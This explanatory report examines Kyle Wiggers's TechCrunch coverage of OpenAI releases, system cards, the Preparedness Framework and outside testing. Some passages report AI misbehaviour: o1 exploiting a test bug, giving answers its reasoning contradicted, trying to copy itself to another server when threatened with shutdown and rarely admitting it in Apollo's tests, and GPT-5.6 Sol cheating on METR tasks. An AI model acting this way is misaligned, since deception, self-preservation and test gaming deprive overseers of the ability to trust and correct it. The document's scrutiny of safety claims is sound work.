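# Kyle Wiggers's reporting on OpenAI model releases and safety claims

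## Wiggers's job at TechCrunch and the documents OpenAI publishes with a model

Kyle Wiggers covered artificial intelligence for the technology news site TechCrunch from March 2022 to June 2025. During that time OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the models GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.1. TechCrunch's stories about them repeated claims about what the models could do, how they scored on tests and what OpenAI had done to make them safe. Many of those claims came from OpenAI's own documents, so how far readers can trust a launch story depends a good deal on what kind of documents those are.

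Wiggers came to TechCrunch from VentureBeat, another technology news site, where he was a senior staff writer on AI. His first day was 28 March 2022, according to Roush (2022), in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, a notice on the media-news site Talking Biz News. Roush (2025), in *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*, reported his promotion on 13 March 2025. He was AI editor for only about three months, but they included a week in April when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 and replaced its main safety policy. Roush (2025), in *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*, reported on 6 June that he would leave the following week for a communications job. He became communications lead at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle.

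### What a reporter has on launch day

OpenAI's staff write the announcement and post it on the company's website. It can show that a model exists, who can use it, what it costs and what OpenAI is prepared to claim in public. It is also an advertisement, and OpenAI has no obligation to include the model's failures.

Even a sober post can differ from the document it announces. OpenAI introduced its new safety policy in a post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which said the company would go on publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. The policy itself, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), commits OpenAI to releasing information "for major deployments", and says the company may redact or summarize it to protect intellectual property or safety. A reporter who read only the post would have reported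 a firmer promise than the policy contains.

OpenAI usually announces a model with charts of its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for scoring and comparing models. OpenAI makes the charts itself, and they show only that some version of the model got a certain score under some settings. The score can rise with test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question, and it also depends on how many attempts the model gets. How impressive the score looks depends on which rival models OpenAI includes. A chart can leave all of this out. The model on the chart may also differ from the one on sale, which mattered for o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI.

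A technical report is a developer's paper on a model's design and performance. When it includes the researchers' methods, it is the best of these sources, because other specialists can check it for mistakes. But the developer chooses what goes in, and a report can look like a scientific paper while leaving out how the developer built the model, so that outsiders can't repeat the work.

The system card is the document in which OpenAI reports the safety tests run on a model and their results. Other developers often call it a model card, and journalists a safety report. OpenAI's staff write this one too. The company described its cards in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report for the Paris AI summit that February. They cover safety evaluations, limits on performance, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing,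 in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI named six systems with cards since mid-2023:

- the image generator DALL·E 3
- GPT-4's vision features
- GPT-4o
- o1
- the video generator Sora
- Operator, an agent that uses a web browser

A card may not be published by launch day. In the same progress report, OpenAI said it would publish a card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, "before we expand access", so the first customers had the tool before its card was public.

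When a card does appear, it can show which tests OpenAI reports having run and what the company concluded from them. A good result is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's policy is to test for dangerous abilities on the highest settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but the figures may describe a model that no customer will use. OpenAI itself regards any one-time test of this kind as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do. A card can also leave out a test that nobody ran, and a reader would have no way to notice.

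A reporter can also talk to people at the company. A spokesperson's answer comes from OpenAI's communications staff, so it is good evidence of the company's position but poor evidence of much else. It can still be the only source for a decision that OpenAI never wrote up, such as the decision to publish no system card for GPT-4.1. An interview is valuable because the reporter can ask follow-up questions, but the company usually has a say in who gives it, and an engineer's account of why a model is safe still comes from the developer.

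### The Preparedness Framework

The safety ratings in a recent system card come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards a release needs. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covered catastrophic risk, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of many people.

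Under that version, staff graded a model as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas of risk, based on specific abilities. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model was "medium" if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat, and "high" if it could do the same for anyone with basic training in the field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. Staff graded each model twice, once without safety measures and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its second grade was "medium" or below, and could go on developing it only if that grade was "high" or below.

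The second version followed on 15 April 2025.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | A grade of "medium" or below once safety measures are in place | For a model at High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
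| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations, at intervals that OpenAI sets | Third parties test the model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse it | The same |

The press first noticed that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the next day that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In 2023 OpenAI had written that a model at the "high" level of persuasion could dramatically affect elections. By 2025 it tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It now defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries,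 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, and OpenAI said it would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The criteria are reasonable for a policy about disasters, but they leave out harm that builds up slowly, including much of the harm people fear from disinformation.

The new condition for release matters more for a reporter. An outsider can look up a grade of "medium" and compare it with the rule, but OpenAI itself judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The company had a decent reason for the change, because it considered the old method of rerunning the same ability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and wanted to test each safeguard separately. Still, the change leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to. The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a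 high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Only people within OpenAI have a vote in the decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reads the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. OpenAI says in both versions that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board provides oversight, and the board can reverse a decision.

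The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the Framework applies to a model when this is unclear. The Framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, as well as incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term, so its coverage depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "frontier".

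Other AI companies also keep this much discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. The criteria are strict for such a young field, and the scores cover only written policies, which may be better or worse than the companies' practice.

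In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the Framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, which none did while Wiggers was at TechCrunch. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model to get that rating, and the post still linked to the April 2025 version.

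### The promises of 2023 and 2024

No federal law required OpenAI to publish a system card while Wiggers was at TechCrunch, but the company had twice promised, alongside other developers, to do so.

The first promise dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies. In the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, with dangerous capabilities covered "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". It should also include significant limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. OpenAI's 2025 description of its system cards repeats much of this wording almost exactly,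 so the card is evidently the report the company had in mind.

The commitments don't make clear which models are "within scope". They apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the bar stays at about the level of GPT-4, and most of OpenAI's later flagship models exceed it. If the frontier moves, a developer would not have to publish a report on a new model that trails the best one already out. The list of named models favours the first reading. The second gets some support from the companies' intention that the commitments last until regulation replaced them, since a fixed bar would soon cover ordinary models. The commitments also set no deadline for the reports and, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day they were announced, left open who would audit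 the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The second promise came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed it, according to the UK government. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, is titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and has two passages on publication. In one, the companies say they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable and unsuitable uses. In the other, paragraph VII, they promise to "provide public transparency" on how they assess and manage risks, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. OpenAI had already published one.

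The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. A developer that describes its new model as below the frontier can easily argue that the Seoul promise does not cover it and, less clearly, that the White House promise does not either. Neither text assigns anyone else to decide whether a model qualifies.

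Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them, and that the European Union's code of practice also calls for such frameworks. Both took effect after Wiggers left TechCrunch.

### Three questions for a launch story

For the years Wiggers covered, a reader has to ask who is making each claim, who has checked it, and what is missing. If a story reports that a new model falls below the High threshold for biological weapons, the claim comes from OpenAI, based on tests it chose and the judgement of a committee its chief executive appoints. Someone outside may have checked the claim, but under the 2025 policy only if OpenAI thought the release warranted it and a tester was available. The story should name the tester and say how much access and time they had. The missing information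 could be a redacted passage, the settings behind a score, or the whole system card. Because a system card usually comes with a release, the reporter has to notice when there isn't one and ask why.

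## What the launch stories on GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 reported and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI withheld something different at each of these launches. It published GPT-4's test scores but not how it had built the model. It didn't release a system card for GPT-4o until nearly three months after launch. It published o1's system card on launch day but hid the model's reasoning from paying customers.

### GPT-4, March 2023

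OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 as a model that takes in text and images and writes text. Its main claim was that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. On safety, OpenAI wrote that six months of work on the model's behaviour had given its best results yet, "though far from perfect". Some readers got these claims directly from OpenAI, as TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* ran the company's text in the first person, starting with "We've created GPT-4".

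TechCrunch interviewed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and reported that GPT-4 scored 4 on the AP Calculus BC exam, an American high-school test marked from 1 to 5. The earlier model scored 1. Brockman admitted that GPT-4 still made mistakes. TechCrunch also reported a delay to image input, which Reuters' *ChatGPT maker starts release of powerful AI known as GPT-4* (2023) described as a research preview. OpenAI did not announce image input for paying ChatGPT users until September 2023.

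OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes both calculus scores and lists the 1 as GPT-3.5's, so the interview did not add a second measurement. The report's percentiles make the 4 less striking. GPT-4 scored about average, somewhere between the 43rd and 59th percentile of students who took the exam, though this was a large improvement over GPT-3.5, which was in the bottom 7%.

The same table also includes several weak results. GPT-4 rated below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the coding site LeetCode. It scored 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams, no better than GPT-3.5. A reporter could have found all of this on launch day, and Scientific American did report the English exam results.

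OpenAI disclosed little about how it had made GPT-4. It described the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It gave no further details of the architecture, the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, the training method or how it assembled the data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

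Competition explains the omissions more easily than safety does. A rival lab can use the size and training cost of a leading model. One safety argument is that publishing how a model was built helps less careful developers catch up, but OpenAI didn't make that argument in the report. It said only that it planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on the trade-off. OpenAI had published the technical details of GPT-3 in 2020. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said OpenAI's scientific communication was now "akin to press releases for products".

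Reporters filled in a little of the missing information over the next few weeks. Unnamed sources told Semafor that GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had a commercial interest in the model, said that training it had cost more than $100 million.

*OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), published by Fortune on the day of the model's release, reported the exam results as scores "the company said it achieved" and immediately followed them with the model's tendency to invent facts. It quoted Altman's tweet that GPT-4 was "still flawed, still limited" and reported criticism of the missing technical details, including the number of parameters. Guzman needed no access to an executive to report any of this. On safety, though, the story relied only on OpenAI's claim that users would find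 GPT-4's guardrails harder to get around.

Nine days later, Wiggers wrote *OpenAI connects ChatGPT to the internet* for TechCrunch, about the plug-ins and browsing mode OpenAI was adding for paying users. These additions meant that a launch story about what GPT-4 could do was out of date by the end of the month.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

Wiggers covered GPT-4o on launch day, 13 May 2024, in *OpenAI debuts GPT-4o 'omni' model now powering ChatGPT*. Later accounts rely on the story for basic facts, such as the release and the model's support for about 50 languages, which OpenAI says cover 97% of speakers.

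OpenAI's main claim for GPT-4o was that a single model could now handle speech, text and images. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said at the launch event that the model "reasons across voice, text, and vision". VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces new free model GPT-4o and ChatGPT for desktop* quoted her and noted that the public could not yet use the live video feature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new multimodal GPT-4 omni combines text, vision and audio*, developers would get text and image input first, and a small group of trusted partners would get audio and video in the following weeks. Most paying subscribers waited until September for the new voice mode.

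Some evidence also came from people outside OpenAI. GPT-4o had set records on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI had entered versions of the model there under names such as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". The results measure which answers people like, which isn't the same as accuracy.

Nobody outside OpenAI had comparable evidence on safety. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the launch. At launch, it had said that the model did not exceed "medium" in any risk area of its Preparedness Framework. The card showed that only persuasion had reached medium, because GPT-4o's text had narrowly crossed the threshold. OpenAI also disclosed that, in rare cases during testing, the model had started imitating the user's voice.

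Neither finding would have stopped the release, since the Framework allowed models rated medium. OpenAI disclosed the voice problem before most subscribers had the new voice mode, which is a fair defence of the timing. That defence doesn't apply to the persuasion rating, which concerned text, because the public had been using GPT-4o for text since May.

The actress Scarlett Johansson brought another omission to light within about a week of the launch. She said that OpenAI had repeatedly asked to use her voice, that she had refused, and that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI withdrew Sky and said that it had hired a different actress for the voice before contacting Johansson. No launch document mentioned that OpenAI had approached Johansson, so a reporter working only from those documents would have had no reason to ask about it.

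### o1, September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 5 December. Earlier models began their answer at once, but OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long, step-by-step chain of thought before replying. This shifts some of the computation from training to test time, when the model is answering. In OpenAI's tests, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of test-time compute, so each doubling of compute raised accuracy by about the same amount.

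OpenAI reported that o1 solved 12.5 of 15 problems (83%) on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, against 1.8 for GPT-4o. It also placed o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, where GPT-4 had rated below the 5th. The exam is marked in whole numbers, so the 12.5 must combine several runs, and a story that repeats only "83%" leaves out how many tries the model had.

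Only one story on the o1 family is certainly by Wiggers, published on 19 March 2025. It reported that o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more compute, was OpenAI's most expensive model yet. It cost $150 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $600 per million of output, 60 times the price of GPT-4o. A reporter can fully check such a claim because the price list is public and binds the company.

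Users could not see o1's raw reasoning. OpenAI forbade them to try to extract it, monitored their prompts, and warned that those who tried could lose access to the model. It cited safety and competition, as it had when it withheld details about GPT-4. The safety reason is stronger for o1, because OpenAI had not trained the chain of thought to follow its content rules, and training a model to keep its reasoning presentable may also teach it to leave out whatever would worry a monitor. Developers still complained that they could no longer see how the model had reached an answer.

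The secrecy also affects the safety claims. The system card OpenAI published with the September release was fairly frank. It rated both models "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and described how o1-preview passed a test that a bug should have made impossible, by exploiting a mistake in the setup. OpenAI also reported that in about 0.38% of cases o1 gave an answer that its chain of thought contradicted. Outsiders could not check that last figure because OpenAI had reserved access to the chain of thought for itself.

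OpenAI said it had given the American and British AI Safety Institutes, two government bodies, early access to o1, so readers knew that independent testers had been able to examine the model but not what they had found. By December, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had reported that o1 deceived more consistently than other frontier models in controlled tests, for example by trying to copy itself to another server when threatened with shutdown. When testers confronted it, o1 admitted what it had done in only about 20% of cases. Apollo had designed these situations to provoke deception, so the results show what o1 could do under pressure but little about how often it would deceive in ordinary use.

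In October, researchers at Apple tested the claim that o1 could reason. They altered mathematics problems that models usually solve by adding a sentence that had no bearing on the answer. o1-preview's performance fell by 17.5%, less than its rivals' did. o1-mini's fell by 29.1%, and that of the worst model they tested fell by 65.7%.

### Attributed claims and true claims

Reporters usually attribute claims like these, as in OpenAI says that GPT-4 passed the bar exam. This is honest and quick, and readers learn whose claim it is, but not whether it is true. A reader who sees the same number in five publications may take it for five confirmations.

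Guzman, for example, correctly attributed the top-10% bar exam figure to OpenAI, but readers could not have learned from that attribution about problems with the comparison group or the grading. Later in 2023, Eric Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, traced the figure to a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. Martínez could reproduce the multiple-choice part of GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400, but problems with how the essays were graded cast doubt on the rest.

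Something similar happened with the best-known safety story from the GPT-4 launch. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested the model for OpenAI, found that GPT-4 could get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to help it by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. The press repeated the story within a day. In June the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell concluded that people had given the model much more direction and many more hints than either the system card or the news stories had indicated. Here the attributed claim made the model look more dangerous than the test justified, so such errors do not always favour the company.

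Even with only a few hours, a reporter can include the weak scores, which were in the same table as the strong ones. Outside researchers were available to comment on launch day, and a reporter can find out with one question which features customers can use and whether there is a system card. Same-day reporting can't supply new measurements. Martínez needed exam statistics, Apple's researchers needed a new set of problems, and all of them needed time with a model that the public had only just received.

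### Disclosure by 2025

Some of what OpenAI withheld in 2023 was still undisclosed two years later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 items, giving one point for each item a company adequately disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and OpenAI's fell by 14 points. Part of the decline may be due to changes in the items, which Wan and colleagues had substantially rewritten since the previous edition. Among the six companies included in all three editions, OpenAI also fell from second in 2023 to second to last in 2025. The new items less easily explain this drop in rank, since they applied to every company.

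The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) covers o3 and o4-mini and gives a score for each item. OpenAI got zero for data acquisition methods. It had answered that its data came from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, but the scorers decided that this left the exact methods unclear. That is strict, since the answer names several sources, but the answer reveals hardly more than OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4. The company also got zero for training compute, hardware and basic model properties, which include size and architecture.

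OpenAI did earn points for testing the models' abilities and risks before release and publishing the results at launch. However, it had become less open about the overlap between training data and test questions. In 2023 OpenAI checked how many exam questions GPT-4 had already seen in training, ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. For o3 and o4-mini, Stanford CRFM recorded no disclosure of this overlap. Wan and colleagues found that no company disclosed it adequately. Without that disclosure, a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from ability and how much from having seen the questions.

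## The o3 benchmark score and the time given to outside testers

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and released it to customers on 16 April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, who live-blogged the announcement, noted that OpenAI was offering access only to researchers willing to help test the model's safety. Until the release, most of the public evidence about o3's abilities came from OpenAI.

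OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the best earlier model, in a chart that The Decoder reprinted in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The jump is remarkable because the test is so hard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page on the original version, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The unpublished problems also should not have been in a model's training data.

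On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% for the released o3. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini, had done better, with o4-mini scoring between 15% and 19%. TechCrunch also reported that o3 had scored lower than OpenAI implied.

### About 45 problems against about 29

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's percentages probably come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI used 290 problems from February 2025 and thinks OpenAI may have used the 180 that made up the test in November 2024. If so, o3 solved about 45 problems in OpenAI's test, compared with about 29 in Epoch AI's. A score of 2% on the smaller set would be three or four problems. No whole number of problems out of 180 is 25.2%, so OpenAI presumably averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.

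Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test, so it could only suggest reasons for the difference. The newer problems may have been harder, but that can't easily explain the whole drop. If the larger set includes the smaller one, a model that solved 45 of the old problems and none of the new ones would still have scored 15 or 16%. The score could be as low as 12% if the 45 included all ten problems that Epoch AI removed to publish as examples, but that is unlikely.

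Test-time compute probably matters more. In *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Maity reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the company got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". As with o1, using many times the usual amount of compute can raise the score a lot. Epoch AI allowed o3 less compute. Its limit is now 1,000,000 tokens per problem, but it raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out, so o3 apparently had about 100,000.

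The software around a model, called a scaffold, also affects the score. In Epoch AI's scaffold, the model can run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time and submits one answer, which earns either one point or zero. A developer could instead run the model many times on each problem and submit the most common answer. Epoch AI said a more powerful scaffold was a possible cause of the difference between its score and OpenAI's, but it did not know what OpenAI had used.

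The released o3 also differed from the December version. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimized it for speed and everyday use and made it cheaper to run, so its scores might differ. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests that people find easy and AI finds hard, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the older of the foundation's two tests at a low reasoning setting and 53% at a medium one. The difference from the preview may not be due only to the change of model, because the preview was also very expensive to run.

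### Lower than implied, but not false

OpenAI's December results also included a lower o3 score of about 10%, the same as Epoch AI found in April, and Chen had named the settings behind the higher score. Epoch AI's retest therefore doesn't contradict any figure OpenAI published. Zhou's explanation is plausible, since most customers would rather have a faster, cheaper model than one that is very expensive to run on a research problem.

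TechCrunch's wording, "lower than implied", is still fair. OpenAI's chart set 25.2% beside 2.0%, although an older model given the same computing power might have beaten 2%. The company then released a different version under the same name. Someone who paid for o3 in April because of the December chart got a model that solved less than half as many problems as they had reason to expect. TechCrunch's phrase describes that gap without accusing anyone of lying. Maity's headline uses "promised" instead of "implied", which goes a little too far because Chen was describing an internal result.

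Epoch AI's April retest gives reporters no evidence that OpenAI's 25.2% score was false, because it used a different version of o3 from the December model. OpenAI therefore remains the only source for that score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, told readers in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI had reported it accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

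### Who owned the problems

Glazer was answering critics who had just learned that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI did not disclose this when it introduced the benchmark in November 2024. It first acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day of the o3 announcement, in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. In January, an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized.

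Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

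Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only in time for the o3 announcement. The contract did not bar it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open with them.

Epoch AI was still finishing the holdout set in January, so it gave no protection in December. Only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training its models on the problems. OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access in training o3. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said OpenAI should disclose how much it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

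That was a reasonable demand, but later results give little sign that OpenAI trained on the answers. If o3 had learned the solutions, the released version, which was cheaper to run, should have kept some of that advantage, but it solved only about a tenth of the problems. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of even harder problems, and withheld 20 of its 48 private problems and their solutions from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Eight problems is a tiny sample, though, and GPT-5 Pro is a later model than o3.

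OpenAI could also have benefited from seeing the problems without training on them. A developer with access can try different scaffolds and settings on the problems and report whichever works best, while a rival without access has to guess which to use.

### METR's 15 days with o3

A developer has good reason to get the best score it can from its model on a mathematics test. But an outside safety tester with little time or basic tools may miss some of what the model can do, making it look safer than it is. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested o3 before its release and said it had done so in a relatively short time and with only simple scaffolds.

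OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days". The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* put the length of the evaluation at three weeks. Both could be right if METR had access for three weeks and did its testing in 15 days. Either way, METR had more time with o3 than with GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model it received a week before release.

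In the same card, OpenAI said it had shared some of its internal test results with METR and helped METR interpret its own results. It had also given early access to the American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, and Pattern Labs, a security company that set o3 a series of hacking challenges. Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. METR was therefore one of several outside testers, but it still had only 15 days for its testing.

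METR estimated that o3 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. It did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk. More time and better tools would probably have raised the estimate. According to OpenAI, METR had also worked on earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved before training is finished. As with FrontierMath, the tested model differed slightly from the one on sale.

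More testing time would have solved only part of the problem. When OpenAI summarized METR's report, it repeated METR's warning that tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only "limited safety assurances". METR also wanted testing during development. The Decoder quoted it as saying that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

### Outside testing after o3

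In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised California on AI governance in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. They wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers get before a release, whether the developer pays them, and whether it limits what they may disclose. To show why such disclosure matters, they cited Epoch AI's "pre-deployment assessment" of o3 on FrontierMath.

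That description is wrong, because OpenAI ran the test before release and Epoch AI published its own test of the released model. The mistake doesn't weaken the recommendation, but METR's work would have been a better example, since METR tested o3 for serious risks before release.

By June 2026 METR was getting a good deal more from OpenAI. For its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received:

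- the final version of the model, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI had hidden from customers since o1
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding scaffold
- answers to a questionnaire about risk

OpenAI also told METR about incidents it had found while monitoring internal use of the model. This arrangement goes well beyond the one for o3, especially on the tools that METR had said were too simple.

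METR still could not produce an estimate it considered robust for how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The figure was about 11 hours if METR counted as failures the runs where the model cheated, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had given METR much better access but not full independence, and Bommasani and colleagues had asked about both.

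### FrontierMath scores since o3

Both of o3's scores come from a flawed version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed much the same. Both scores may therefore understate o3's ability, though the errors don't explain the gap between the two scores.

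| Model | Problems | Score | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, December 2024 preview | Probably 180, original version | 25.2% | OpenAI |
| o3, April 2025 release | 290, original version | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 290, original version | 38% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Tiers 1–3, corrected | 87% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Tier 4, corrected | 88% | Epoch AI |
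| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tier 4 | 98% | OpenAI |

The last score appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model. Tier 4 has fewer than 50 problems, so Astra missed about one. This is again OpenAI's own figure, but it fits with outside evidence. Astra also set a record on an index of mathematical ability in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. For mathematics, the dispute over whether o3 solved 10% or 25% of the easier tiers is now of historical interest.

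The reporting problem persists. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later ARC Prize test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, explained that the model scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Both scores are real, but a story that gives only one leaves out how much the software contributed.

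Published figures can also change after reporters have used them. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had changed GPT-6 Astra's published evaluation figures after the launch. OpenAI had also added a section to o3's system card on 24 April 2025, eight days after that model's release. The online copy of the card is now dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the release, so reporters who want to show what OpenAI claimed at a launch need to save the page that day.

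## The missing GPT-4.1 safety report and the Superalignment computing pledge

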